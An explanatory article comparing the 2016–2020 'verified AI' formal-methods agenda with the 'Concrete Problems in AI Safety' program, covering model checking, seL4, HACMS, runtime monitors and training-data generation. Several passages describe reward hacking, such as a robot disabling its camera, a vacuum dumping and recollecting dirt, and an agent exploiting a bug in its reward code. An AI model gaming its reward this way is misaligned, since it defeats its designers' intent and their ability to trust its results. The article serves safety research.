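# The verified AI agenda of formal methods researchers and its relation to machine learning safety, 2016 to 2019

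## What are formal methods, and what did AI safety mean in 2016?

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying, designing and checking hardware and software. Engineers use them where a mistake would be expensive or dangerous, as in processors and aircraft. In July 2016, three researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, proposed extending them to artificial intelligence under the name "verified AI". The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, funded related work from 2017. Days before the Berkeley proposal, in June 2016, researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley had published a different program for studying the safety of machine learning by training systems and observing how they go wrong. Both groups wanted AI systems that do no unintended harm, but their fields had different habits and different ideas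 of what counts as good evidence.

### The verification question

The Berkeley proposal, *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016), starts from the standard verification problem. A verifier takes a model of the system (S), a model of its environment (E), and a property the system should have (Φ). It returns yes if S satisfies Φ in E, and no otherwise. A no usually comes with a counterexample, a run of the system that violates Φ, and some tools also supply a proof with a yes. Wing (2020) points out in *Trustworthy AI* that a proof covers every input or behavior the model allows, even when there are infinitely many, while a tester tries inputs one at a time.

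McMillan (1999) gives a simple example in *Getting started with SMV*, a tutorial for a program that verifies hardware designs. A controller runs the traffic lights at a crossing where a two-way street running north and south meets a one-way street running east. Sensors detect waiting cars, and the controller records a request for each direction. The north and south lights may turn green only when no east request is recorded, and the controller then sets a one-bit lock. The east light may turn green only while the lock is off. When the north or south light turns red, the controller releases the lock unless the other is still green. The property Φ is that the east light is never green together with the north or the south light. In temporal logic, a notation for statements about time, Φ is written G ¬(East ∧ (North ∨ South)), where G means "at every moment from now on".

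SMV finds a counterexample to this design, even though it looks right. The south light is green and the last southbound car drives off. Just as the south light turns red, a northbound request turns the north light green. The code for the south light checks the north light, which is still red at that instant, and releases the lock. The north light is now green with the lock off, so the next eastbound car gets a green light too. Someone running simulations could easily miss this coincidence for a long time. McMillan adds one condition to fix it. Before releasing the lock, the south code now also checks whether the north light is about to turn green.

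After the repair Φ holds, and the argument is short enough to follow by hand. Take three statements:

1. Whenever the north or south light is green, the lock is on.
2. Whenever the east light is green, an east request is on record.
3. The east light is never green together with the north or south light.

All three statements are true at the start, when every light is red. Suppose they are true at some later moment. The east light can turn green only if the lock is off, and then by statement 1 the north and south lights are red. Neither can turn green in the same step, because they can do so only when there is no east request. If the north or south light turns green, there is no east request, so the east light is red by statement 2 and stays red. Statement 3 therefore remains true after the step. Statement 2 remains true because the controller erases the east request only when it turns the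 east light red. Statement 1 remains true because turning a light green sets the lock, and the repaired code no longer releases it at that moment. This last step fails for the original design, at the point where SMV found its counterexample.

SMV finds the answer by brute force. The controller has seven one-bit registers, so it has at most 2⁷ = 128 states, and SMV can check every state the controller can reach for green lights in crossing directions.

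A controller that kept every light red forever would also satisfy Φ. McMillan therefore adds a second kind of property, that every waiting car eventually gets a green light, and the repaired design fails it. If the north and south lights turn red at the same instant, the code for each leaves the other to release the lock, so the lock stays on and all traffic stops permanently. Another small change fixes this, but the proof now needs the assumption about E that drivers do not sit forever at a green light, which SMV cannot prove. McMillan warns that if such an assumption is false, the properties "proved" from it are invalid.

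### Model checking, theorem proving and solvers

SMV is a model checker. Clarke, Emerson and Sifakis introduced model checking in the early 1980s. Their Turing Award lecture, *Model Checking* (2009), describes it as a way to avoid handwritten proofs, which became too hard for large programs. A model checker searches all the states of a finite model and reports either that a given property holds or how it fails. The main obstacle is state explosion, since n processes with m states each can have mⁿ combined states. Listing the states one by one works up to about a million. For larger models, researchers leave out detail or use data structures that represent huge sets of states compactly.

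In interactive theorem proving, a person constructs the proof and a computer checks each step. The method can handle infinite state spaces and much richer properties than a model checker can, but it takes a lot of expert labor.

Many tools use a solver for part of their work. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. It tries a value for one variable, works out what follows, and backtracks when it reaches a contradiction. An SMT solver also handles arithmetic and other kinds of data. To verify a property, the tool uses the solver to search for a case in which the property is false. Any such case is a counterexample, and if none exists, the property holds. De Moura and Bjørner (2011), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories*, give the example of a routine that searches a sorted list by adding the positions of its two ends and halving the sum.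 In ordinary arithmetic, this always gives a position inside the list. With 32-bit integers, however, 2³⁰ + 2³⁰ becomes a negative number, and a solver that models such integers exactly finds this case.

### Where the field's confidence came from

Chip makers had a strong financial reason to adopt these methods, since they often cannot patch a flaw in a processor after selling it. Some Intel Pentium processors divided certain numbers wrongly, and after the flaw became known in 1994, Intel took a charge of $475 million. *Chips with Confidence* (2016), a set of slides on verification at Intel, cites a 2003 estimate that a similar flaw would by then have cost $12 billion. In 2016 Seshia and colleagues called formal verification a routine part of circuit design.

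Software took longer. The landmark was seL4, a microkernel (the small core of an operating system that runs with full control of the hardware). In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) used the theorem prover Isabelle/HOL to prove that the kernel's C code never departs from an abstract specification of its behavior. The kernel therefore never crashes or gets stuck in an infinite loop, whatever the programs running on it do. The kernel has 8,700 lines of C, and the proof ran to 200,000 lines. Designing and writing the kernel took 2.2 person-years, and proving it correct took about 20, including the development of new tools.

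Student projects and an adaptation to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in the C code before the team began verifying it in earnest. Verification found another 144. That is impressive, though a few student projects are a weak substitute for systematic testing. The proof also assumes, among other things, that the compiler, the hardware and 1,200 lines of startup code are correct. Klein and colleagues concede that it cannot show that the specification describes what users expect.

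DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS) tried the methods on whole vehicles. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how professional attackers with full access to the source code first took over a commercial quadcopter in flight. Researchers then rewrote much of its software with tools that rule out whole classes of bugs, and proved, for instance, that the aircraft drops any message that lacks valid credentials. After six weeks the attackers had found no way in. In the next phase, DARPA made the test harder by giving the attackers administrator rights from the start on one part of the onboard computer, which ran an unverified vision program under Linux. They destroyed the vision program during a flight, but seL4 kept them out of everything else and the aircraft flew on. Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter, also withstood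 the same round of security tests. According to Fisher's *Formal Methods at Scale*, this success led Congress to direct the Pentagon to study the program's methods.

These results are narrower than "an unhackable helicopter" suggests. HACMS covered only remote attacks that exploit software errors, and its results depended on the hardware being correct. Its proofs showed that a failure of the vision program could not spread, but not that the program interpreted its images correctly.

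Fisher and colleagues also describe a study in which other researchers tested C compilers with random programs. The researchers found 325 bugs, a few of them in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. CompCert's bugs were all in things the proof assumed to be correct, namely its model of the hardware and a part of the compiler it did not cover. The researchers found no case of the verified part producing wrong code in six years of computing time.

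### Safety as a machine learning problem

In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts a system until it scores well on an objective function, a numerical measure of success, so nobody writes out the system's behavior line by line. In reinforcement learning, the system (or "agent") acts in an environment and learns to collect as much reward as it can. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) examined how such training leads to accidents, which they defined as unintended and harmful behavior resulting from poor design. They sorted five problems by where the design goes wrong and illustrated each with an imaginary office-cleaning robot.

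Two of the problems come from a wrong objective. One is negative side effects. A robot rewarded only for moving a box across a room may knock over a vase on the way, because the objective gives the vase no weight. The other is reward hacking, in which the agent finds a way to score well that defeats the purpose of the task, as when a robot rewarded for seeing no mess shuts off its camera.

Sometimes the designer has a good objective that is impractical to evaluate often. An office cleaning robot, for example, should throw away candy wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask the staff about every object. Scalable oversight is the problem of training the robot to behave properly when it can get only a few such answers.

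The last two problems arise during learning, even when the objective is right. Safe exploration means trying new actions without doing irreparable damage. The robot may experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical outlet. Distributional shift is a difference between the conditions in which a system is trained and those in which it is used. A robot that learned its job in offices may be dangerous in a factory, and may give no sign that its training doesn't apply there.

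Amodei and colleagues chose these problems because researchers could start experimenting on them right away. For side effects, they suggested a toy world in which an agent must move a block past vases whose positions change each time, to test whether it learns not to break them without being told. For oversight, they suggested showing the agent its reward in only a tenth of the training runs and measuring how much more slowly it learns. They mentioned formal verification as one possible tool among many. It would have been hard to give it a larger role because nobody had a formal specification Φ for "do not disturb anything that matters", and finding a usable substitute was much of the research problem.

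### Verification and validity

*Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2015) had earlier listed both concerns together. It drew on a conference held that year and was the basis of an open letter with more than 8,000 signatures. It named four areas of research for making AI robust. Verification is about whether a system meets its formal requirements, and validity is about whether a system that meets them may still behave in ways nobody wants. Security is about deliberate manipulation by outsiders, and control is about people's ability to correct a system once it is running.

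They wrote the typical result of verification as a conditional: if the environment satisfies assumptions φ, then behavior satisfies requirements ψ. In the terms of the Berkeley proposal, φ describes the environment E, and ψ is the property Φ. An agent verified this way can still do harm in two ways. The assumption φ may be false in the real world, as it would be at McMillan's crossing if a driver fell asleep at a green light. Or the agent may satisfy ψ, but ψ leaves out something that people care about. Their example of a bad ψ is telling a robot vacuum cleaner to clean up as much dirt as possible. If the robot can also empty its dirt container, it will repeatedly dump the dirt and clean it up. The requirement should have been about how clean the floor is.

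No verifier would catch this, because the vacuum cleaner does satisfy its requirement. The requirement can't be verified either, because that would take a separate formal definition of "desirable", and there is none. Programmers already knew this difficulty, and Russell and colleagues note that writing a correct specification is often harder than writing correct code. The vacuum cleaner's dumping is also a plain case of what Amodei and colleagues would call reward hacking, and what they call distributional shift is close to a false φ. The machine learning program was therefore working largely on the two gaps that a verification theorem leaves open.

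Russell and colleagues still wanted to prove theorems about AI systems. They cited seL4 and HACMS as signs of progress and hoped to verify AI systems part by part, then combine the guarantees. But they expected this to be harder than verifying ordinary software, whose correctness is defined against a fixed and known machine. A robot's designers know its surroundings only in part, so one option is to prove only that it acts correctly given the information it has. Learning makes verification harder still, because the statistical guarantees then available mostly covered simple, idealized settings and required impractically large amounts of data even there. For the longer term, they added the problem of systems that modify themselves. Such a system would have to show that its successor is reliable, but Gödel's incompleteness theorem prevents a formal system from doing this in the obvious way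 for another as powerful as itself.

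## What did the 2016 proposal for verified AI ask for?

Engineers know how to write a verifier's three inputs, S, E and Φ, for a processor or a traffic light controller. Seshia and colleagues concluded that even producing these inputs would be hard for a system with parts that learn. The first version of their paper, written for a workshop in 2016, listed five challenges: modeling the environment, writing the specification, modeling a system that learns, generating training data, and making verification scale. They paired each challenge with a principle, usually a direction for research and not yet a working method.

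The running example is a self-driving car that must keep a minimum distance from every other object while it moves. In *Principles for Verified Learning-Based CPS*, a set of slides on cyber-physical systems (physical equipment under software control), Seshia (2017) writes this requirement as G (dist(car, object) > Δ), where Δ is the minimum distance. G means "always", as it does in the formula for McMillan's crossing, and this formula is no more complicated than that one. The difficulty comes from the street around the car and the part of the car that recognizes objects.

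### Modeling the street

The classic successes of formal verification, such as device drivers, involve systems that interact with their environment through a well-defined interface. Researchers can verify such a system without knowing which signals will arrive at the interface. They use a model in which the environment can do anything the interface allows, including things that never happen in practice, so a proof that covers every behavior in the model also covers the real behavior. Such a model is called over-approximate.

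This approach fails in rush-hour traffic because nobody can list every variable that matters, let alone every way those variables might change. If the modelers put no limits on what other road users do, the verifier will return many counterexamples in which a nearby car swerves into the autonomous one for no reason. No controller could prevent those crashes, so the designers learn nothing from them.

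Human drivers are particularly hard to model. Researchers can fit a model of a driver to recorded behavior, but its accuracy depends on the data and on which features the designer chose to include. Seshia and colleagues therefore want such models to include a measure of their uncertainty. For example, if the estimated probability that a driver will change lanes is between 0.05 and 0.2, the verifier should check that whole range rather than a single best guess. They also want the car to keep collecting data as it drives, and to act in ways that help it learn about the drivers around it, such as whether one is distracted.

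Their main proposal for E, however, was "introspective" environment modeling, which starts from the car and works out which assumptions A about the street are sufficient for Φ, so that the car keeps its distance whenever A is true. The car must be able to check A while driving. Ideally, A is also the weakest sufficient assumption, so that it covers as many situations as possible. But the weakest assumption may depend on something the car cannot measure, in which case engineers would have to settle for a stronger one. If a human operator is involved, A should also be simple enough to use in explaining to them why Φ is no longer guaranteed.

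In *Introspective Environment Modeling*, Seshia (2019) works through an example by hand. An autonomous car is traveling at 20 m/s in a clear lane. The lane to its right holds a line of five slow cars, A to E, any of which might pull out. The autonomous car needs 40 m to stop, which Seshia takes to last two seconds. Lanes are 3 m wide and cars are at most 2 m wide, so if every car is centered in its lane, the autonomous car passes the slow ones with a gap of at least 1 m. Seshia concludes that it can avoid a collision if car A is moving sideways at less than 1 m/s and car B, farther ahead, at less than 0.5 m/s. Cars C, D and E are beyond the braking distance, so their sideways speed does not matter yet. The autonomous car rechecks these assumptions every few milliseconds. If they fail, it must respond, for example by switching to a more cautious mode with a weaker guarantee.

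The two-second figure is too low. A car that brakes evenly from 20 m/s over 40 m takes four seconds to stop, so the limits on sideways speed should be stricter. Seshia calls this kind of reasoning tedious even for such a small example and wants algorithms to do it.

The example also needs a change to Φ, because the car cannot monitor its distance from objects it does not detect. Seshia replaces Φ with a property about the objects within sensor range over the next two seconds. The replacement is valid only if the new property implies the original one over that period. It does here because Seshia assumes a perfect laser sensor that covers the whole scene, but it would not if a pedestrian were hidden behind a parked van.

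A must fail well before Φ does, or the warning comes too late to be useful. Seshia describes an algorithm from 2014 that provides this lead time for a toy problem. On a road made of numbered squares, a car has to keep another car in sight while a third may get between them. No controller can always succeed. The algorithm builds a graph of all the ways the other two cars can force a failure, then cuts the graph at least T steps before any failure occurs. Each cut yields an assumption of the form "if the cars are in these squares now, the others will not be in those squares next". With T = 1, the algorithm found three assumptions. When one of them fails, the car hands control to its driver at least one step before a failure can occur. Seshia acknowledges that the method has to build the whole graph, which rules out large problems, and that it treats both the road and the sensors far too simply.

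The guarantee is still conditional, like the theorem "if φ, then ψ" that Russell and colleagues described in 2015, but here the car should detect when the condition stops being true.

### Specifying the car and not the recognizer

Formal methods researchers normally split a large system into parts and write a specification for each. In the car, the object recognizer, which labels what is in camera images as a person, a vehicle or something else, is difficult to specify. To prove it correct, somebody would first have to define mathematically which possible images show a person. Seshia and colleagues thought this would be hard and perhaps impossible.

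The proposal recommended that engineers precisely specify the end-to-end behavior of the whole car, or at least of a larger subsystem that contains the recognizer, and leave the recognizer itself without an exact specification. The distance requirement can be stated without defining a person. It still holds if the recognizer mistakes a cyclist for a pedestrian and the car brakes anyway, but it fails if the recognizer misses the cyclist and the car drives on. Seshia's slides include a similar pair of actual misclassifications by the same neural network, one probably harmless and the other a real hazard.

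Distance is easy to specify, but researchers came to disagree about whether anyone can write comparable requirements for less physical tasks.

Engineers still need some way to test the recognizer, so the proposal suggests specification mining, in which a program infers a "likely specification" from examples of how the system behaves. By 2020 Seshia and colleagues had a more definite plan, which was to start from Φ and derive the constraints that the recognizer must meet for the whole car to satisfy Φ.

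Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, later did something very similar for an aircraft. A 24-layer neural network estimates from pictures of a taxiway how far the plane is from the center line and at what angle it is pointing. A controller then steers. The plane must stay within 8 m of the line and within 35 degrees of its direction. The researchers left the network out of the analysis. They modeled the controller and the plane's motion, using a coarse grid of positions and angles, and computed the weakest assumption about the network's estimates that keeps the plane safe.

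One of the resulting requirements applies when the plane is more than 2.7 m to the right of the line and pointing more than about 12 degrees to the right. The network may then wrongly report that the plane is near the center or that it is pointing roughly straight ahead, but not both, because the controller turns left after either mistake alone but goes straight after both. This requirement can be stated without defining what a taxiway looks like.

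Păsăreanu and colleagues could not prove that the network meets the assumption, so they proposed a monitor to check the network's estimates during operation. They calculated how often this monitor would detect a violation, using error rates measured on 11,108 images. For both versions of the network they tried, the probability of at least one violation approached 1 as the plane taxied for longer. The monitor keeps the modeled plane safe, but it will almost certainly interrupt the plane's taxiing eventually.

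Logical specifications also differ in form from machine learning objectives, because a logical property is either true or false, while training requires a number to optimize. Seshia and colleagues recommend logics that provide both a truth value and a number. If Δ is 2 m, a drive in which the car's closest distance to any object is 3 m could score +1, and one in which that distance is 0.5 m could score −1.5. A positive score means that the drive satisfies Φ, and the size of the score is the margin.

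### Modeling a system that learns

Verification usually starts from an exact description of S, such as a C program or a circuit design. The modeler then leaves out irrelevant detail until the problem is small enough to handle. A trained network's parameters also describe it exactly, but it is far from obvious which of them are irrelevant.

The 2020 version of the proposal gives figures for an automatic emergency brake. Seshia and colleagues used networks with up to 60 million parameters. Each camera image has 1,000 × 600 pixels with three color values per pixel, and each value has 256 possible levels. The number of possible images is therefore 256 raised to the power 1,800,000, a number with more than four million digits. By comparison, McMillan's traffic light controller had at most 128 states.

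Some systems also continue to learn while in use, so a proof about the recognizer may no longer apply after it learns from new traffic. The verifier must either allow for such changes in advance or repeat the verification as the system changes.

The corresponding principle was to develop abstractions of learned components and explanations from them. An abstraction replaces the component with a simpler model that existing tools can analyze. For the car, the simpler model might ignore pixels and give only the probability that the recognizer misses an obstacle at a certain distance. If the recognizer outputs a confidence level, the model of the whole car has to carry that uncertainty through to the braking.

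A learner that explains its predictions in a form that logical tools can use is easier to model. Explanations would also help when the car comes too close to something. Engineers could then use existing methods for tracing failures to find which part was responsible, for instance by asking whether the car would have stopped in time if the recognizer had been right.

This was probably the least developed of the five principles. The 2020 version adds a more practical idea, the "semantic feature space". The verifier alters meaningful features of a road scene, such as the position of another car, rather than pixels, and a rendering program turns each scene into an image. There are far fewer such scenes than images, so a search is more likely to find the ones that matter. Any failure it finds could also plausibly happen.

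### Generating training data

Engineers already used formal methods to generate tests for circuits and to find security holes in software. For these purposes, a single input that exposes a bug is a success. A learning system can also be retrained on the inputs that made it fail, and then the makeup of the whole set matters.

Seshia and colleagues wanted a data generator whose examples are legal and realistic, and whose overall distribution meets stated requirements. A tester looks for a small change to an image that flips the recognizer's answer, but an unrestricted search may well return images that no camera would ever record. Even if every image is realistic, a training set of near-copies of one strange accident would be a poor sample of traffic. To generate suitable data, Seshia and colleagues proposed "randomized formal methods", with control improvisation as their main candidate.

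The idea came from jazz. Fremont, Donzé and colleagues (2014), in *Control Improvisation*, wanted a program that plays variations on a melody. The variations should obey the harmonic rules of the style, resemble the original, and differ from one performance to the next. An expanded paper with the same title, Fremont, Donzé and Seshia's *Control Improvisation* (2017), defines an improviser as a program that generates random strings of symbols under these conditions:

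- **Hard constraint:** every string it generates is legal.
- **Soft constraint:** with probability at least 1 − ε, the string is also admissible, which usually means similar enough to some reference.
- **Randomness requirement:** every legal string has a probability between λ and ρ.

The example uses strings of three binary digits. A string is legal if it has no two 1s in a row, which leaves 000, 001, 010, 100 and 101. It is admissible if it also differs from 001 in at most one place, which leaves 000, 001 and 101. If the designer allows only admissible strings (ε = 0) and wants no string to appear more than a quarter of the time (ρ = 1/4), the task is impossible, because three strings can then make up only three quarters of the output. If up to a quarter of the output may be inadmissible (ε = 1/4), the program can choose evenly among the three admissible strings and 100, but it would never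 produce 010. A designer who wants every legal string to have a chance can require each to appear at least an eighth of the time (λ = 1/8). The program can then produce each admissible string with probability 1/4, and 010 and 100 with probability 1/8 each.

Whether an improviser exists depends only on how many strings there are of each kind. If N strings are legal and M of them are admissible, Fremont and colleagues prove that an improviser exists exactly when

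- 1/ρ ≤ N ≤ 1/λ,
- M ≥ (1 − ε)/ρ, and
- N − M ≤ ε/λ.

The impossible case above fails the second condition, which requires M to be at least 4.

Counting the strings can be the hard part. An efficient algorithm exists if machines with a fixed amount of memory can check both constraints by reading a string once from left to right, without guessing. For many richer kinds of constraint, the problem is at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logical formula, which nobody knows how to do efficiently. Fremont and colleagues had also shown that if the test for admissibility can be any computer program, no algorithm can always decide whether an improviser exists.

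For the car, each string would encode a traffic scene. The hard constraint excludes impossible scenes, such as two cars in the same place. The soft constraint keeps most scenes close to real traffic, and the randomness requirement stops the generator from repeating the same few scenes. Someone still has to define "close to real traffic", because the theory takes that definition as given. The Berkeley group later built tools for generating scenes, but in both 2017 and 2020 Seshia and colleagues described the theory of control improvisation as "still in its infancy".

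### Scale

The last challenge in the 2016 proposal was the amount of computation verification requires. Even an ordinary program can have too many states for a model checker to handle easily. A car adds continuous quantities such as speed and position to its software's discrete steps, making it a hybrid system. Modeling other drivers may require probabilities. The requirements may also be numerical, such as how much room the car leaves, but most verification tools give only a yes or no result.

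Verification of such systems is in general undecidable, which means that no algorithm can give the right answer in every case, however fast the computer. Seshia and colleagues point out that it is undecidable even whether a linear hybrid system, whose equations are comparatively simple, can ever reach a given state. In their view, researchers can either look for restricted classes of problems that are realistic and still solvable, or accept methods that sometimes give no answer or a wrong one.

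Falsification, the second route, treats verification as an optimization problem, using a numerical score of the kind described above. A program simulates a drive, computes the car's smallest margin over Δ, changes the scene slightly, and keeps the changes that shrink the margin. A drive with a negative margin is a counterexample, but failing to find one does not prove that the car is safe. Car makers were already using such methods on conventional control systems.

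Seshia and colleagues count falsification as formal verification because it starts from a formal specification, though they note that some people call it "semi-formal". This is a broader usage than in seL4 or McMillan's tutorial, where verification ends in a proof or an exhaustive search. Parts of the "verified AI" program therefore do not aim to prove that an AI system is safe.

### Revisions and concessions

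The October 2017 version changed the end of the list. It made training data and scale parts of a single challenge about "computational engines" for training, testing and verification. The new fifth challenge was "correct-by-construction" design, in which engineers build a system so that it meets its specification from the start. The 2017 version described this as perhaps the toughest challenge, since a full solution depends on solving the other four.

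The proposal's principle for the fifth challenge was formal inductive synthesis, which means learning from examples while also satisfying a formal specification. Usually a learner works with an oracle that answers its questions. For the car, the oracle could be a falsifier. The learner trains a recognizer, the falsifier looks for scenes where the recognizer's mistakes bring the car too close to something, and the learner trains again with those scenes included. This ties the fifth challenge to the fourth, since the same search supplies both counterexamples and training data. When the falsifier finds no more counterexamples, the recognizer has no known failures, but it has not been proven correct.

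The 2017 version also discusses learning inside a safety envelope. Engineers first compute a region of operation in which the car is safe, and a learning algorithm may then adjust the controller only within that region.

The July 2020 version keeps the five challenges but adds more on building systems from parts. Seshia and colleagues note that engineers usually verify a large system by giving each part a contract, which guarantees certain properties of its outputs if its inputs meet certain assumptions. No theory of such contracts existed for AI-based systems, partly because the recognizer had no specification. A later magazine article based on the paper expands the list to fifteen principles, three for each challenge.

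The stated goal also became more modest, changing from systems that are "provably correct" with respect to mathematical requirements in the earlier abstracts to "strong, ideally provable, assurances" in the 2020 abstract. The change was less sudden than it appears from the abstracts, because the later phrase was already in the introduction of the 2017 version. For a time, the paper contained both definitions.

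Seshia and colleagues wrote in 2017 that correct-by-construction design would be "difficult, if not impossible" in many settings, because verification is undecidable in most cases and the environment is so hard to model. Autonomous driving, the source of their running example, was one such setting. In 2020 they said the same of verification itself, unless engineers make restrictive assumptions. They expected that even if researchers solved every problem of specification and verification, nobody would be able to prove such a system safe unconditionally.

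Seshia and colleagues concluded that designers must combine verification before release with checks during operation. One model is the Simplex technique, which pairs a complex module that may fail with a simple backup that engineers have verified. In the car, the learned system would drive as long as the assumptions hold, and the backup would stop the car when they fail. The backup needs no specification of a pedestrian, but the car must detect when to switch, which requires assumptions it can monitor. In 2017 they reported that they could extract such assumptions "in simple cases". In 2020 they changed this to "in very simple cases", and called the wider problem of turning assumptions into monitors and responses largely unsolved.

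## How did the two agendas see each other in 2016?

Both papers appeared within days of a workshop on safety and control for AI, held at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on June 27 and 28, 2016. In the university's *Workshop on Safety and Control for Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the organizers asked how AI researchers, the people who put AI to use, and the "assurance community" could work together. The assurance community, which includes the formal methods field, consists of researchers and engineers who look for evidence that systems are safe.

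### The workshop

The workshop's first day was a technical meeting, and the second was a public event co-hosted by the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. In *Workshop Explores How Artificial Intelligence Can Be Engineered for Safety and Control*, Spice (2016) quotes the organizer, William Scherlis, as saying that engineers were only beginning to settle on ways of building AI-based systems, so they could still make safety part of normal practice. Scherlis hoped to do this without giving up too much of the systems' ability to learn.

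Dario Amodei presented "Concrete Problems" on the first day. The program in Carnegie Mellon University's *Recorded Sessions* (2016) lists three verification researchers in a second-day session called "Mathematical Models and Reasoning": Jeannette Wing, then at Microsoft; Kathleen Fisher of Tufts University, who co-wrote the account of HACMS; and Sarah Loos of Google.

None of the Berkeley researchers is on the program. The university had invited white papers for the technical meeting, and Seshia and colleagues wrote the first version of their proposal in response. They published it on July 1, three days after the workshop ended.

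One attendee later published notes and warned that they were selective. The attendee was interested in the control problem, the question of how people could stay in charge of AI systems far more capable than themselves, and picked out points that bear on it, so the notes make superintelligence look like a more common topic than it was. Even so, according to the notes, most of the talks were about verification and reliability in current systems, such as automated vehicles and medical software. This is probably right, because the attendee's selection favored the opposite impression.

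According to the notes, speakers kept asking for more rigorous demonstrations of safety. Some also feared that an accident would turn the public against AI and stop research. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, mentioned a period of 12 to 24 months when discussing this risk. Few people took superintelligence seriously, and some in the audience were amused when Eric Horvitz of Microsoft brought it up. Amodei thought it was too early to work on such systems directly, and that the best preparation was to make present ones safe.

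The main division at the workshop was between near-term and long-term concerns, and Amodei and the verification researchers were broadly on the same side. The notes record little argument about methods. Moore mentioned random testing and theorem proving, and said that attempting a proof often uncovers dangerous cases. Loos warned that proving an AI system safe can take an enormous amount of computation because the system can behave in so many ways. Wing wanted AI systems to reason about uncertainty, and about continuous and discrete quantities together.

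### What each paper said about the other field

Amodei and colleagues published their paper before the Berkeley proposal came out, but they discussed the field behind it in a short survey of related efforts near the end. They praised researchers on cyber-physical systems for an "impressive and successful effort" to verify the entire federal system for preventing collisions between aircraft, and mentioned similar work on traffic control. They added, however, that these researchers had so far paid little attention to modern machine learning, where formal verification is "often not feasible".

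Few verification researchers would have disputed this judgment in 2016, though Amodei and colleagues gave no argument for it. They also did not distinguish between verifying a learned component and verifying the whole system around it, so their remark does not address the main idea of the Berkeley proposal.

Seshia and colleagues cited "Concrete Problems" and described their perspective as complementing it. They hoped that the various ideas together would lead toward verified AI. In this brief, friendly remark, they did not mention any of the five problems.

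### What "Concrete Problems" borrowed from verification

Amodei and colleagues used ideas from verification, mostly in their discussion of distributional shift. There they recommended thinking about machine learning in terms of contracts, like those that engineers write for the parts of a large system. Most machine learning systems have an unwritten contract that requires the data in use to have exactly the same distribution as the training data. This strict condition is rarely met and difficult to check, so Amodei and colleagues wanted systems that work under weaker conditions.

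One such condition is covariate shift, in which the mix of inputs may change but the relation between an input and its correct answer must stay the same. If p₀ is the distribution in training and p* the distribution in use, the condition is p₀(y|x) = p*(y|x), where x is the input and y the correct answer. Engineers can then estimate how well a system will do in use by weighting each training example by p*(x)/p₀(x).

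Suppose 90% of the test images for a pedestrian detector show daylight and 10% show night. The detector is wrong on 1% of the daylight images and 20% of the night images, for an overall error rate of 2.9%. If half of the actual driving is at night, each daylight image gets a weight of 5/9 and each night image a weight of 5, and the estimated error rate rises to 10.5%. If only a handful of the test images showed night, their weights would be very large and the estimate would depend almost entirely on them.

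Amodei and colleagues worried that nobody can test the covariate shift assumption. Testing it requires correct answers for the new data, and engineers usually have few or none, so the system could fail without warning. Seshia and colleagues wanted assumptions that a car can check while driving, and a car can't check this one.

"Partially specified" models make assumptions about only some aspects of the data's distribution. In one example, the correct answer is a linear function of the input plus some noise, y = ⟨w*, x⟩ + v. The modeler assumes only that the noise v averages zero for every x, which is enough to identify the parameters w*. These parameters still give the smallest squared error if the distribution of x changes. Economists had developed many methods of this kind. Amodei and colleagues found them promising but did not know whether they would work for anything as complex as modern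 machine learning.

Two other ways to get better contracts came more directly from control engineering and formal methods. In model repair, engineers alter a trained model to give it certain safety properties. Reachability analysis works out which states a system can get to. Amodei and colleagues describe a version in which a system may improve its performance only as long as a known, cautious policy can still bring it back to a safe region. As far as they knew, nobody had combined this with a way of detecting unfamiliar inputs. The combination would be much like the Berkeley design for a car that can fall back on a more cautious mode.

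The Berkeley researchers knew reachability analysis well. Seshia and colleagues list work in which Claire Tomlin and others used it to keep groups of drones safe. Tomlin, also from Berkeley, spoke on the second day of the workshop.

Amodei and colleagues applied similar reasoning to safe exploration. A quadcopter can try new maneuvers high above the ground because a person or another program will have time to rescue it. With a model of its flight, it can predict whether an action would take it out of the safe region. It may dive toward the ground if a trusted policy can still pull it out in time. They preferred this to writing a separate rule for every danger. Such rules work for a helicopter that only has to avoid the ground, but probably not for a system that runs a power grid.

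Amodei and colleagues discuss ordinary software verification as a defense against reward hacking. The code that computes an agent's reward may contain a bug such as a buffer overflow, in which data spill into memory meant for something else. An agent that finds the bug could use it to give itself a very high reward. To prevent this, they suggest verifying or testing parts of the system, and perhaps building a highly reliable "core" that keeps the rest of the agent under control. seL4 had already shown that this kind of verification was feasible. Verification would not help if the code correctly computed a badly designed reward.

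### How the two lists match

Neither paper compared the two lists of problems item by item. The table below does so, using the Berkeley list from 2016.

| Concrete problem | Closest verification challenge | Common ground | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative side effects | Writing the specification | A stated goal can leave out things that people care about | Partial |
| Reward hacking | Writing the specification | A system can meet a stated goal in a way nobody wanted | Partial |
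| Scalable oversight | None | None | None |
| Safe exploration | Modeling a system that learns | The system learns only where it can still recover from mistakes | Strong |
| Distributional shift | Modeling the environment; generating training data | Engineers test unfamiliar conditions, and the system detects when its assumptions fail | Strong |
| None | Making verification scale | None; this challenge calls for faster proof engines, such as SAT and SMT solvers | None |

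The two agendas overlapped strongly on the two problems that can arise even when the objective is correct. Both groups could take the goal as given and ask whether the system would still behave well in an unfamiliar environment or while it was learning. According to Amodei and colleagues, these problems also had the most existing research to build on.

Side effects are harder to fit into the verification program because somebody must first define them. Amodei and colleagues considered penalizing a robot for any difference between a room's current and initial states, but the robot would then also try to stop everyone else from changing anything. They also considered comparing the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. But doing nothing isn't always harmless, for instance if the robot is carrying a heavy box when it stops. Any such penalty also depends on how the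 robot's software describes the room, since it can treat a spinning fan as constant or as constantly changing.

Seshia and colleagues avoided such questions by choosing a requirement about distance. A verifier could also check a robot against a side-effect penalty, but only after someone had settled these questions.

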